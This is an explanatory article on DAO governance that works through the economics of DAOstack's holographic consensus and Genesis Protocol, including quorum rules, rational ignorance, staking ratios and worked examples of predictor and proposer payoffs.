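# Holographic consensus and other economic incentives in DAO governance, and whether participants act as the models assume

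## DAOs, votes and the assumption of rational participants

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members keep their shared money and rules in software on a blockchain, and vote on how to use the money and change the rules. Some DAOs run exchanges or lending services, others hand out grants, and a few work much like cooperatives. According to *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024), technologists began to discuss the idea around 2013, and by 2022 some 1.6 million participants were managing 16 billion dollars across more than 13,000 DAOs. Some DAOs try to make better decisions by paying or charging people for how they vote or forecast. For example, holographic consensus, the voting system of the platform DAOstack, rewards people who correctly predict which proposals will pass. All of these designs rest on an assumption about how people respond to money,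 and the evidence for it is mixed.

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and maintain together, usually with no bank, company or government in charge. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that users sign their transactions cryptographically and the network groups the transactions into blocks. Each block carries a cryptographic link to the one before it, so tampering with an old entry can be detected. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain and run by the network's computers. It can hold and pay out money.

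In a DAO the smart contract contains both the treasury and the rules for spending it. Nobody can spend the money without the group's approval, and an attempt to do something outside the rules fails, as the Ethereum project's introductory page *What is a DAO?* explains. (Ethereum is the blockchain on which many DAOs run.) This protection depends on the code being correct. The first large attempt, a kind of investment fund called TheDAO, attracted 150 million dollars in a month in 2016 and then lost 50 million to a hacker who found an error in its code, as Davó and colleagues (2025) recount in *The rise and fall of DAOstack*.

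On an open blockchain, anyone can create a thousand accounts without proving who they are, which makes "one person, one vote" hard to enforce. Most DAOs instead attach votes to a governance token, a digital asset that people can buy and sell and that usually carries one vote. The exchange Uniswap gave its token to more than 250,000 accounts in September 2020, and its DAO started shortly afterwards. DAOstack, by contrast, gave members reputation, which is voting power that a DAO grants and its holder cannot sell or transfer.

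### One grant, from proposal to payment

OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to a widely used set of governance contracts, uses a grant to a team of developers as its example. In most DAOs, the proposer posts a draft on a forum and collects comments before anything reaches the blockchain. Members call this stage a "temperature check". Some DAOs then require the proposer to hold a minimum number of tokens. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) puts Uniswap's threshold at 2.5 million tokens.

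The formal proposal consists of a description in ordinary language and an instruction in code. For the grant, the instruction is a single call to the token's own contract to transfer a set amount to the team's account. In OpenZeppelin's example, after a one-day delay, the governance contract records each account's voting power based on its balance at that moment. This stops anyone from voting and then passing the tokens to a friend to vote with again. Voting stays open for a week. Holders vote for, against or abstain, or leave the choice to a delegate, who casts their votes while they keep the tokens.

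If the proposal passes, it usually enters a timelock, a compulsory wait before it can be carried out. The voting website Tally gives two days as the usual length in its documentation, *OpenZeppelin Governor*. Members who dislike the decision can withdraw their money during this time. After the wait, the contract can run the instruction and move the tokens to the team's account without a treasurer's approval.

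Many DAOs are less automatic than this. Recording a vote on a blockchain requires a fee, and Han and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 dollars for an average Ethereum transaction in 2021. Voting websites such as Snapshot avoid the fee by collecting votes off the blockchain. Someone must then carry out the result by hand. This is often a small committee whose members jointly hold the keys to the treasury, and they can refuse.

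### How many votes are enough

A hypothetical DAO has 1,000,000 tokens, each worth one vote, and a treasury of $2 million. Someone asks it for a $500,000 grant. Holders of 45,000 tokens vote for the grant, holders of 15,000 vote against, and the holders of the other 940,000 don't vote.

Under a relative majority, which requires more votes for than against, the grant passes three to one. Under an absolute majority, which requires more than half of all voting power, it fails because it needs more than 500,000 votes in favour. It would have fallen 440,000 short even if everyone who voted had supported it. A quorum is an intermediate rule that sets the least voting power that must take part, or be in favour, for a relative majority to count. According to OpenZeppelin's guide, most contracts of this type use 4 per cent of the supply, here 40,000 tokens. The grant meets that quorum but would not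 meet the 20 per cent that the exchange Bancor requires for decisions on fees.

In OpenZeppelin's standard version, votes for and abstentions count towards the quorum, but votes against do not. If the same 60,000 votes had split 35,000 for and 25,000 against, the grant would have won the vote but missed the quorum. Another 5,000 abstentions would have let it pass.

Both high and low voting requirements carry risks. Suppose the DAO receives thirty proposals a month and each takes half an hour to read. If decisions need an absolute majority, the holders of more than half the tokens must each spend fifteen unpaid hours a month reading, or proposals stall. A low quorum makes theft easier. If tokens sell for 2 dollars, a stranger can buy 40,000 of them for 80,000 dollars, propose to send himself the whole treasury, and take 2 million dollars if nobody else notices that week. Davó and colleagues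 report that DAOstack's developers described the same dilemma, in which requiring too much collective attention stops a DAO from growing and requiring too little exposes it to bad decisions and collusion.

One option is to reward some people for identifying which proposals need the whole group's attention. Everyone else can then safely ignore most proposals, provided the reward leads people to sort them well.

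### Paying for good behaviour

Cryptoeconomics is the practice of using rewards and penalties to bring about the behaviour that a decentralised system needs. According to Brekke and Alsindi's *Cryptoeconomics* (2021), Ethereum's developers began using the term in 2014 and 2015, but the model was Bitcoin. Bitcoin pays the people whose computers maintain its ledger, and is designed to make contributing more profitable than attacking. Ethereum's developers applied the idea to many other kinds of behaviour, including how organisations run themselves.

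The idea behind these incentives is much older than blockchains. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) observed that a coal miner digs to earn a wage, and other people get coal. Much of economic theory, he added, consists of proving that people who pursue their own ends can still serve their social function efficiently, at least under certain conditions. Economists have a few terms for stating these conditions.

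A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, judged by their own preferences and beliefs. Downs defines it more narrowly, as an agent who acts only when the extra return exceeds the extra cost. Rational agents need not be cold or greedy. A member who values an hour of her time at 20 dollars would rationally refuse 10 dollars to spend it reviewing a proposal, but would rationally accept if she also valued her enjoyment of the work at 15 dollars.

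A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per person, from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Suppose two members, Ana and Ben, face a proposal with a hidden fault. Checking it costs 2 dollars' worth of time, and a check by either of them saves each of them 3 dollars. If Ana checks and Ben does not, she ends up 1 dollar ahead and he ends up 3 ahead. She would lose by stopping and he would lose by checking too, so this is an equilibrium. If checking costs 4 dollars instead, a lone checker ends up 1 dollar behind. The only equilibrium is then that nobody checks, although a single check would cost the pair 4 dollars and save them 6.

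A mechanism is incentive compatible when each participant does best for herself by doing what the designer wants, such as reporting honestly. Suppose the DAO offers Ana and Ben 2 dollars for a check. If the payment requires evidence, such as the faulty line of code, a lone checker now finishes 1 dollar ahead and the work gets done. If the payment goes to anyone who ticks a box marked "checked", someone who ticks it without looking finishes 2 dollars ahead, compared with 1 dollar for honest work. Only the payment that requires evidence is incentive compatible, even though the sum is the same.

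### The argument in steps

Suppose a DAO pays people for correct forecasts of whether a proposal deserves to pass. Written out, the case for expecting good decisions from this runs as follows:

1. People notice the reward and understand what earns it.
2. The reward outweighs the cost of acting, which includes the time spent reading and any money at risk.
3. No larger gain from outside the mechanism pulls the other way.
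4. People act independently of one another.
5. Their forecasts are good enough to be worth combining.

Therefore self-interest leads the group to the decision the designer wanted.

The second and third premises concern two kinds of payoff. The intended payoff is the reward or penalty the designer wrote into the rules. An outside payoff is any other gain or loss from the decision, such as the grant itself, a bribe, or a bet that the token's price will fall. A forecaster who expects to earn 6 dollars from an honest prediction, and whose reading time is worth 4 dollars, has a reason to take part. If she also stands to receive the 500,000-dollar grant, the 6 dollars will not influence her much.

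The standard illustration of how independence and competence combine in group decisions is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, starts from this theorem to analyse DAO voting. It applies to a question with one right answer and voters who each have the same, better than even, chance of finding it. If they judge independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that likelihood approaches certainty. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98 per cent of the time.

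Both conditions can fail. If all 101 voters copy the same well-known member, the group is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as that member alone. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, 101 of them will choose correctly in about 2 votes out of 100, so adding voters makes the group less accurate. Strnad also assumes, for the sake of the analysis, that every voter wants the group to reach the correct answer. A designer who pays for forecasts is trying to avoid relying on that assumption by making it profitable to be right.

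Even if all five premises hold, the argument has a gap, because software cannot observe whether a proposal "deserves" to pass. A real mechanism has to base its payments on something it can observe, such as whether the proposal did pass, where a price ended up, or what most other people answered. Self-interest then produces good forecasts of that substitute. Whether those forecasts lead to good decisions depends on how closely the substitute matches what the members want.

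### Why a small holder stays ignorant

Downs also gave the best-known reason to doubt the second premise. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, which followed the article in the same year, he argued that an individual's vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", in a passage that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces. A voter enjoys the benefits of a well-informed electorate whether or not she is well informed herself, and she cannot supply those benefits alone if the others are badly informed, so she does not inform herself. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes another passage, in which Downs concluded that for a great many citizens rational behaviour "excludes any investment whatever in political information per se". Economists call it rational ignorance when people do not inform themselves, or do not vote, because the cost exceeds the expected benefit of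 their own vote.

In the imaginary DAO, voting can cost a member far more than she can expect to gain from it. Suppose the 500,000-dollar grant would be pure waste and she holds 100 of the 1,000,000 tokens, so her share of the loss is 50 dollars. Her 100 votes against matter only if the grant would otherwise win by fewer than 100. If the other members cast 60,000 votes, and every margin from a unanimous no to a unanimous yes is equally likely, the chance of that is 100 in 120,000, or 1 in 1,200. The expected benefit of her vote is therefore 50 dollars times 1 in 1,200, or about 4 cents. Voting takes perhaps an hour of reading, worth 20 dollars to her, and possibly a transaction fee. In a DAO where most votes are one-sided, the assumption of equally likely margins overstates her chance of deciding the vote.

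An hour of reading that gives a 1-in-1,200 chance of saving 500,000 dollars is worth about 417 dollars to the members together, roughly twenty times what it costs. But the member who does the reading bears the whole cost and receives one ten-thousandth of the benefit.

A bigger holding raises both a member's share of the loss and her chance of deciding the vote. A member with 20,000 tokens would lose 10,000 dollars and has a 1-in-6 chance of tipping the result, so her vote is worth about 1,667 dollars to her. That is 40,000 times what a vote is worth to a member with one two-hundredth of her tokens. On this reasoning, we should expect DAOs to have low turnout and a few dominant voters even if every member is perfectly rational, and Strnad describes most DAOs that way. Strnad adds a reason for low turnout that doesn't apply to national elections. Some holders own small amounts of many tokens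 to spread their risk, and studying each project would defeat the purpose.

Paying people to vote increases turnout without making voters better informed. On a website without fees, 1 dollar is enough to make someone click, but not enough to make them do 20 dollars' worth of reading first. Strnad finds that extra participation can improve decisions or make them much worse, depending on who the new voters are. The more ambitious designs therefore tie payment to the content of a vote or forecast and make participants risk some of their own money.

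### Telling one failure from another

Suppose a DAO offers 10 dollars for each correct forecast, but hardly anyone takes part or the forecasts are poor. The members may be irrational, in the sense that they are not optimising. They may have misread the rules, misjudged the odds, or carried on out of habit when they had a better choice. If so, a clearer screen or a simpler rule might help where a larger reward would not.

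Participants who seem irrational may be pursuing gains that the designer left out of the model. A member may stake money on her own weak proposal because it pays her salary. An outsider may vote for a ruinous change because he has bet against the token. Friendship and reputation can also motivate such choices. Because these participants already calculate well, teaching them the rules would change nothing or would make them better at exploiting the rules.

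Alternatively, abstaining may be optimal. If a correct forecast earns 10 dollars but requires 20 dollars' worth of reading time, the theory predicts an empty market. In that case the designer has modeled people correctly but misjudged the amounts, and a larger reward or information that takes less time to read should bring them in.

These explanations can be hard to tell apart because a blockchain records what an account did but not why. Someone who never noticed a reward may be careless, or may have sensibly decided that small rewards are not worth looking for. Copying a well-informed neighbour violates the assumption of independence, yet it can be the best choice for the person who copies. However, an observer who is free to invent hidden motives can make any behaviour look rational, which makes the claim that people are rational meaningless. An outside payoff explains behaviour only if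 there is separate evidence for it, such as a grant in the treasury's accounts, a bribe with a price, or a loan that someone took out the day before the vote.

The reason a mechanism fails also determines whether the members or the designers have to change. Brekke and Alsindi complain that when simple economic rules produce unintended results, designers tend to treat the shortfall as a problem "with humans", or blame an implementation that did not follow the protocol closely enough. Blaming members is partly fair if they really do fail to optimise. But if they did not vote because the reward was too small, or voted for a ruinous proposal because it paid them more than the mechanism did, they acted as the designer assumed people would.

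## How holographic consensus works

Holographic consensus lets a DAO pass a proposal with only a few votes if people have first bet enough money that it will pass. *Holographic Consensus*, a page of the DAOstack platform's documentation, defines the term more broadly as any technique for making decisions that accurately represent a whole group while requiring fewer members than usual to take part. The technique that DAOs on the platform used was a smart contract called the Genesis Protocol.

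Holographic consensus is named after holograms because a piece cut from a hologram still shows the whole image, though less sharply. Davó and colleagues explain that the people who place bets are likewise supposed to act as a "hologram" of the DAO's opinion. If these bettors can tell what the members want, most members don't need to vote.

### Charging for attention

DAOstack co-founder Matan Field saw the dilemma between strict and lenient voting rules as the main problem of DAO governance, and called it a tension between scalability and resilience. According to *Holographic Consensus*, an article by the DAO research project P2P Models, he defined scalability as the ability to make many decisions as more people join, and resilience as the ability to tolerate faulty behaviour.

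In its white paper, first published in October 2017, DAOstack treated members' attention as a scarce resource and proposed charging for it. A DAO would limit how many proposals were open at once. The others would wait in a queue, and staking tokens on a proposal would move it up.

If the imaginary DAO opens only ten of its thirty monthly proposals, a conscientious member spends five hours a month reading instead of fifteen. The charge also discourages people from submitting junk. But a charge alone cannot separate useful proposals from harmful ones, because someone hoping to take $2 million from the treasury can outbid a team that wants $5,000 to repair a website.

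Letting a random jury of members decide each proposal would also save attention, but an attacker could keep submitting dishonest proposals until one passed. Suppose each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of drawing a jury that approves it, submitting it costs 20 dollars and success pays 50,000 dollars. Each attempt returns 50 dollars on average, 30 more than it costs, so the attacker should submit as many as possible. The jury is equally easy to fool whether the proposal concerns a website or the whole treasury.

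The Genesis Protocol uses bets instead. Someone who stakes tokens on a proposal gains if the members approve it and loses the stake if they reject it. A thief can still pay for attention to his proposal, but he loses his stake if that attention leads members to vote against it. Other people can bet against the proposal, so they can profit from spotting a bad one.

The bets use a token called GEN, which DAOstack describes as the platform's "collective attention token". People could buy it on cryptocurrency exchanges. GEN gives holders no votes in the DAOs that use the protocol, and they use it mainly to bet on how those DAOs will vote.

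### The life of a proposal

Each DAO chooses its own time limits and minimum stakes. The figures below are the sample settings in DAOstack's *Holographic Consensus Explainer*. The best source for details that the explainer leaves out is the contract's code, which has been available since April 2019 on Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum's records.

Every new proposal starts as *queued*. The DAO automatically places a bet of at least 250 GEN against it, called the downstake. Members can vote, and anybody can stake GEN on either side. A queued proposal needs an absolute majority to pass, and an absolute majority on either side decides it immediately. If neither side reaches one within 45 days, the proposal expires. The long period gives members of a large DAO time to assemble a majority without leaving old proposals open indefinitely.

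A proposal becomes *pre-boosted* when the stakes in its favour are large enough relative to the stakes against it. It must then stay above the required ratio for one day. During that day, people who think the members will reject it can stake against it, and if they stake enough, it goes back to the queue. Without this waiting period, a single large bet could change the voting rule before anyone could respond.

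People can add to their bets, but DAOstack's *Genesis Protocol*, an earlier technical guide, specifies that later stakes from the same Ethereum address must be on the same side as the first. A person can get around this restriction by opening another address.

After the day has passed, the proposal becomes *boosted*. Staking stops, and the proposal can no longer return to the queue. It now needs only a relative majority, and voting stays open for seven days. Votes from the earlier stages still count, and nobody can change a vote already cast.

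A boosted proposal needs no quorum. It passes if one member votes for it and nobody votes against it, however little reputation that member has. If the votes are tied or nobody votes, the contract rejects the proposal. Members therefore have the seven days to stop a proposal that the bettors should not have supported.

A short vote with no quorum gives people a reason to hold back a large block of votes until just before the deadline, when opponents have no time to respond. The *quiet ending period* prevents this. If the leading side changes during the last two days of the seven-day vote, voting continues until two days after the change. Every further change restarts the two days. A reversal one hour before the deadline therefore extends voting by 47 hours.

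The contract is set up with "no" in the lead, so the first vote in favour counts as a change of leader. If every member waits until the sixth day to vote, the first vote in favour automatically extends the voting period.

When a vote ends, the contract marks the proposal "executed", meaning decided, whether members approved it or voted it down. The contract then reports the result to the DAO's other software, which can make the payment if the proposal passed. A proposal that runs out of time in the queue is marked "expired" instead, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who has staked on it.

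A proposal doesn't change state on its own, because a smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction. Each new vote or stake makes the contract check whether the proposal should change state, and anyone can request a check directly. If a proposal finishes its day of pre-boosting on Monday but nobody sends a transaction until Wednesday, the seven days of voting begin on Wednesday.

### How much money a boost requires

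Let *F* be the GEN staked for a proposal, *A* the GEN staked against it, and *n* the number of proposals that are already boosted. The DAO also chooses a constant, *c*. The proposal qualifies for boosting when

F / A > cⁿ

If no proposals are boosted, the right-hand side is 1 whatever the value of *c*, so the stakes in favour only have to exceed those against. Each boosted proposal multiplies the required ratio by *c*.

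Suppose a DAO uses a constant of 1.2 and has five boosted proposals. The required ratio is 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.49. Someone requests a $500,000 grant, and the DAO stakes its usual 250 GEN against the proposal. Supporters must stake about 2.49 times that amount, or just over 622 GEN, to get it boosted.

Carla has read the discussion and expects the members to approve the grant. She stakes 400 GEN on it, which makes the ratio 400 to 250, or 1.6, too low to change the grant's status. David agrees and adds 300 GEN. The ratio is now 700 to 250, or 2.8, and the grant becomes pre-boosted.

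A few hours later, Erin stakes 50 GEN against the grant. The ratio falls to 700 to 300, or 2.33, and the grant returns to the queue. Erin's 50 GEN raise the amount supporters need by about 124 GEN, from 622 to 746. David stakes another 100 GEN in support, the ratio rises to 2.67, and a new one-day period begins.

The grant could still fall back without anyone staking against it. If another proposal becomes boosted that day and no boosted vote ends, the required ratio will be 2.99 at the end of the day, and Carla and David will be about 96 GEN short. Conversely, the required ratio drops whenever a boosted vote ends.

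This is how much GEN supporters need if the DAO's 250 GEN are the only stake against a proposal:

| Proposals already boosted | Required ratio | GEN needed in favour: more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 250 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 300 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 622 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1,548 |
| 15 | 15.41 | 3,852 |
| 20 | 38.34 | 9,584 |

A gradual limit has replaced the white paper's fixed number of open proposals. If supporters will never stake more than 2,000 GEN on one proposal, this DAO can have twelve boosted proposals at once, because a thirteenth would need about 2,229 GEN. With a constant of 2, it could have only three. A DAO whose members have little time can choose a high constant, and one that wants to process many small requests can choose a low one. The stake needed for a boost rises with congestion, but the DAO's own contribution to the winnings stays at 250 GEN, so each staked token earns less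 when many proposals are boosted.

DAOstack states in the explainer that the constant can be 1, which would keep the required ratio the same however many proposals were boosted. But the published contract only accepts values above 1 and up to 16, in steps of 0.001. This makes little practical difference, because with a constant of 1.001 and twenty boosted proposals, supporters would need about 255 GEN, compared with 250 if the constant were 1.

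The downstake can also rise. The contract takes a percentage of the average amount staked against the DAO's currently boosted proposals, counting other people's stakes as well as the DAO's own, and uses the result as the next downstake if it is higher than the minimum. At DAOstack's sample percentage of 10%, the average would have to exceed 2,500 GEN before the DAO staked more than 250 GEN against a new proposal.

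### Who gets the stakes

The DAO bets against a proposal, even a good one, because otherwise a predictor who staked on it could win nothing unless someone else bet against it. DAOstack explains that this bet, called the downstake, gives predictors an economic reason to look for proposals that will pass. It works as a finder's fee, which the DAO pays only if the members approve the proposal.

The downstake also makes the boosting rule workable. Without any stakes against a proposal, the contract would have to divide by zero, and even the smallest bet in favour would be infinitely larger than the bets against it.

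The explainer gives a single formula for a successful bet, which multiplies the predictor's stake by the downstake and divides the result by the total of the winning stakes. Carla and David each have 400 GEN on the grant, so the formula gives each of them 400 times 250 divided by 800, or 125 GEN. Taken literally, the formula would return 125 GEN to Carla after she staked 400 and predicted correctly.

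The contract pays her more, 550 GEN in total. It returns her 400 GEN, gives her half of Erin's 50, and lets her claim the 125 from the DAO. DXdao's *Holographic consensus*, the user guide of a DAO that ran on the platform, describes the same rule, under which winners recover their stake and also receive what the other side staked, including the DAO's share.

If the members reject the grant, Carla and David lose everything they staked. Erin and the DAO divide the 800 GEN in proportion to their own stakes, so Erin gets one sixth and the DAO gets the rest. If the grant expires in the queue, everyone's stake is returned. The gains and losses, before any fees, are as follows:

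| | Stake | Grant passes | Grant voted down | Grant expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 400 for | +150 | −400 | 0 |
| David | 400 for | +150 | −400 | 0 |
| Erin | 50 against | −50 | +133 | 0 |
| The DAO | 250 against | −250 | +667 | 0 |

The refund on expiry protects people who support a proposal that nobody else notices. Their tokens are locked for up to 45 days, but they get them back. However, the refund also means that if Erin stakes enough against a bad proposal to keep it in the queue until it expires, she earns nothing for helping the DAO. She profits only if members vote the proposal down, which in the queue would take an absolute majority.

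A staker can be paid even if the proposal is never boosted. If Carla stakes 1 GEN on a queued proposal, nobody else bets on it, and it passes by absolute majority, she can claim the entire 250 GEN. If a proposal passes and nobody has bet on it, the DAO pays nothing.

Unlike everyone else, the DAO does not hand over any tokens when it places its bet. The contract takes Carla's 400 GEN immediately but only records the DAO's 250. If Carla wins, she has to claim her 125 GEN in a separate step, and the payment goes through only if the DAO has that much GEN. If the DAO's account is empty, she still receives the 425 GEN that the contract already holds and can claim the 125 later if the DAO acquires enough.

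Winners can also lose part of their money to the person who closes the vote. Since the contract cannot act on its own, it pays a fee to whoever triggers the final step after a boosted vote ends. The fee starts at 1 per cent of all the GEN staked in favour and rises by one percentage point every 15 seconds. After five minutes it is 21 per cent, or 168 GEN for the grant, and Carla's profit falls from 150 GEN to 66. After about 25 minutes it reaches 100 per cent, and Carla would lose 250 GEN even though she predicted correctly.

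Carla can easily avoid this by closing the vote herself as soon as the time is up, using a second command in the contract that doesn't pay a fee. Competition should also keep the fee low, because anyone who waits for a larger one risks losing it to somebody faster. But Carla has to know about the second command and remember to use it, or rely on someone else to do so. The explainer's summary of rewards does not mention the fee.

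### Votes that money cannot buy

Members of a DAOstack DAO vote with reputation. Davó and colleagues describe an original plan in which members would earn it by participating actively, completing tasks and voting in line with the community's values. In practice, DAOs usually handed it out when they were founded or through later proposals. DAOstack made reputation non-transferable to keep rich people from accumulating power. Someone with enough money can buy GEN and use it to make a proposal easier to approve, but cannot buy the reputation needed to vote for it.

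The protocol also rewards members in reputation. In DAOstack's sample settings, a member whose proposal passes receives 500 units. A DAO can also put early voters' reputation at risk. If it sets the percentage at risk to 4 per cent, a member who votes with 1,000 units while the proposal is queued or pre-boosted gives up 40 of them. If the final result matches her vote, she gets them back, along with a share of what early voters on the losing side gave up. If the proposal expires, she gets only her 40 units back. Members who vote during the boosted stage don't put reputation at risk. This option rewards early voters for agreeing with the outcome, whether or not the outcome is wise. DAOstack notes that many DAOs set the percentage to zero.

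DAOstack expected voters and predictors to be largely different people. According to Davó and colleagues, it planned an open network of predictors, motivated by short-term profit, who would help DAOs make decisions without necessarily belonging to them. A predictor could look for promising proposals across twenty DAOs, and each DAO's members could then focus their limited time on the proposals that predictors had picked out. DXdao's guide contrasts this with delegation, which also saves members time but concentrates votes in fewer hands.

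Another reason to separate voting from predicting is that the protocol needs bets that carry information about other people's opinions. An outsider with no votes and no interest in a grant can make money only by predicting the members' decision correctly, but a member with a lot of reputation can bet on a proposal and then help it win. If she is also receiving the grant, her bet shows only that she wants the money.

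Small DAOs have difficulty finding enough predictors. Gitcoin's *Holographic Consensus* (2026), a short guide from an organisation that funds open-source software, recommends the system for communities large enough to sustain both voters and predictors. Gitcoin also warns that wealthy participants can manipulate the bets and that the selection may hide proposals that matter to a minority. Predictors earn money by finding proposals that will pass, so a minority's proposal can be a poor bet even if it is valuable.

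Even honest, independent predictors forecast the result of the vote, which can differ from what the membership as a whole wants. DAOstack argues that the rewards give predictors a reason to ensure that decisions represent the members well. But the contract pays according to the votes cast, which don't show how the other members would have voted. Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 units of reputation, and a boosted proposal wins by 3,000 to 1,000. The predictors who backed it collect their winnings even if the holders of the other 996,000 units would all have opposed it.

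The defence against this is that members can vote whenever a proposal looks bad. If predictors expect the 996,000 members to vote against an outrageous proposal, they will not bet on it, and the members will rarely need to act. But members who see predictors sorting proposals well have less reason to keep watching, and the less they watch, the safer it is to bet on a proposal most of them would reject. The system therefore saves members' attention only while enough of them remain ready to vote.

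The contract allows the same person to be both a voter and a predictor. Predicting requires staking GEN and voting requires reputation, but a person can have both. A member can request a grant for herself, stake GEN on the request to get it boosted, and then vote for it.

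## What a self-interested predictor would do under these rules

The Genesis Protocol's rules are exact enough to calculate when a bet is worth making. The calculations here are derived from those rules, not taken from published research. They use DAOstack's sample settings, including the 250 GEN downstake, and start with an outsider who has no votes in the DAO, wants only to make money, and judges a bet by its average result.

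### How sure a predictor has to be

Let *r* be the final ratio of stakes for to stakes against. Since winners divide the losing stakes in proportion to their own, each token a predictor stakes on a proposal earns 1/*r* if the members approve it, and she loses the token if they vote it down. If the chance of approval is *p*, her expected gain per token is

p × (1/r) − (1 − p)

This is positive only when

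p > r / (1 + r)

The more proposals are already boosted, the more confident a predictor must be that another will pass before she stakes on it. At a ratio of 1, she needs the chance of passing to be above 50 per cent. With five proposals already boosted, supporters have to push the ratio above 2.49, and the break-even chance rises to 71 per cent. With ten it is 86 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

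A predictor's payoff depends on the ratio at the end of staking, which nobody knows when they bet. The contract divides the winnings according to the final totals and gives early stakers no advantage, much as a racetrack pool does. Suppose Carla is 75 per cent sure that a proposal will pass and stakes on it when the ratio is 2.5. If later supporters raise the ratio to 4, she needs an 80 per cent chance of winning to break even, and she cannot withdraw her stake.

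She should also allow for the risk that the DAO doesn't have enough GEN to pay her. If the whole opposing stake is the DAO's and she puts the chance of being paid at 80 per cent, the break-even chance at a ratio of 1 rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

### What one proposal can pay

If only the DAO stakes against a proposal, its supporters can win 250 GEN between them, however much they stake. The dollar value of that prize has varied widely. DAOstack gave the rate in its main token sale as 711 GEN per ether, Ethereum's own currency. According to Davó and colleagues, the sale raised 45,000 ether worth $30 million in April 2018, so one GEN cost about 94 cents and 250 cost $234. The highest market price in CoinGecko's *Convert DAOstack to US Dollar (GEN to USD)* is 66 cents, on 13 August 2020, which would make the prize worth $165. CoinMarketCap's *DAOstack price* lists an undated last known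 price of just under 3 cents, which would make it worth $7.

The predictor has to weigh her costs against this. Half an hour of reading costs her $10 if she values her time at $20 an hour. She also pays a fee to Ethereum for each transaction. Etherscan lists a fee of 0.0349 ether for one stake on 24 September 2020 and 0.0092 ether for another on 11 December. Both stakes required the same amount of computation, but the price of computation was almost four times as high in September. The value Davó and colleagues give for another DAO's treasury implies a price of about $165 per ether in January 2020. At that price, the September fee was nearly $6. Ether had risen by September, and claiming the winnings takes further transactions, so $16 for reading and fees together is a low estimate.

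An outsider should take part only if

p × winnings − (1 − p) × stake > cost of reading + fees

Suppose no proposals are boosted yet, and Carla thinks a proposal has a 90 per cent chance of passing if boosted. As the only supporter, she would win the same 250 GEN whatever she staked, so she should stake 251, just enough for the boost. Her expected gain is 225 GEN minus 25, or 200. At GEN's highest market price that was worth $132, well above her $16 of costs. At the last known price it is worth less than $6, so she should not bet. The bet covers her costs only if GEN trades above 8 cents.

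This assumes that every proposal she reads is worth a bet. If she has to read four to find one, her costs rise to $46 and GEN has to trade above 23 cents.

### How other predictors dilute the reward

A $132 profit would attract competitors. Suppose several outsiders agree that the proposal has a 90 per cent chance, and each chooses the stake that is best for her given what the others stake. If *N* is the number of predictors and *A* the total staked against the proposal, each expects to make

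p × A / N²

before costs. The square appears because competitors affect her twice. They share the prize with her, and they also make it worthwhile to stake more, which increases her loss if the proposal fails.

| Predictors | Stake each (GEN) | Final ratio | Expected profit each (GEN) | At 66 cents per GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 1.0 | 200 | $132 |
| 2 | 563 | 4.5 | 56 | $37 |
| 3 | 500 | 6.0 | 25 | $17 |
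| 4 | 422 | 6.8 | 14 | $9 |
| 10 | 203 | 8.1 | 2 | $1.50 |

If each predictor has costs of $16, a fourth would make all four lose money. Even at the highest market price, only three outsiders can predict on this proposal without losing money on average, and the third barely covers her costs. Each of the three risks about $330 to make $17 on average. If a predictor had to buy the GEN first, a 5 per cent fall in its price before she could sell it would eliminate the expected profit.

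The ratio approaches 9 as more predictors join, and odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a 90 per cent chance. With many competing predictors, anyone could therefore infer the predictors' beliefs from their stakes, which is what a DAO would want. But by then the profit is close to zero, too little to compensate anyone for the time spent reading the proposal.

Copying makes this worse. Carla's stake is visible on the blockchain, so David can save $10 by staking after her without reading the proposal. He earns as much per token as she does. Votes are visible too, and members cannot change them. If a member with a lot of reputation has already voted yes, a predictor may learn more about the outcome from that vote than from half an hour with the proposal, and can profit without adding any judgement of her own.

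### Betting on one's own proposal

The calculation is different for someone who wants the proposal to pass. Farah, a developer, asks the DAO for $5,000 for work that will take $3,000 worth of her time, so approval is worth $2,000 to her. No other proposals are boosted, nobody else will stake on hers, and without a boost it will expire. At 66 cents per GEN, her stake of 251 GEN is worth $166 and the DAO's downstake is worth $165.

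Suppose she thinks the members have only a 20 per cent chance of approving it. An outsider who made the same bet would lose $100 on average. Farah gains $300 on average, because one time in five she gets the $2,000 as well as the downstake. Before fees, her break-even chance is

stake / (stake + downstake + gain from approval)

which comes to about 7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the outsider. If approval were worth $100,000 to her, she would need a chance of only about 1 in 600. The required stake doesn't depend on the size of the request, so the demand for confidence is weakest for the people who stand to gain most.

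Staking on one's own proposal is therefore rational, and we should expect proposers to do it often, because the grant is an outside payoff many times larger than the intended one. Davó and colleagues found that members placed most of the stakes. The stake still deters some people. Farah would keep her tokens if she thought she had a 3 per cent chance of getting the grant. But when she does stake, others learn only that she thinks her gain, multiplied by her chance of getting it, justifies the risk.

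The DAO also pays proposers a finder's fee for their own proposals. A proposer can collect more by splitting her request. If she asks for $1,000 five times in succession and wins each time, she collects five downstakes, worth $827 in total, instead of one worth $165. She could also propose something trivial and uncontroversial, such as a vote of thanks to the volunteers, and win 250 GEN when it passes. Members can vote such proposals down, but doing so takes time and a transaction fee.

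### Betting against a bad proposal

An opponent's odds are the reverse of a supporter's, so each token staked against a proposal earns *r* tokens if the members vote it down. The bet is profitable on average when the chance of rejection exceeds 1/(1 + *r*), which is only 29 per cent at a ratio of 2.49. A thief who stakes more on his own proposal therefore raises the return for anyone who bets against it.

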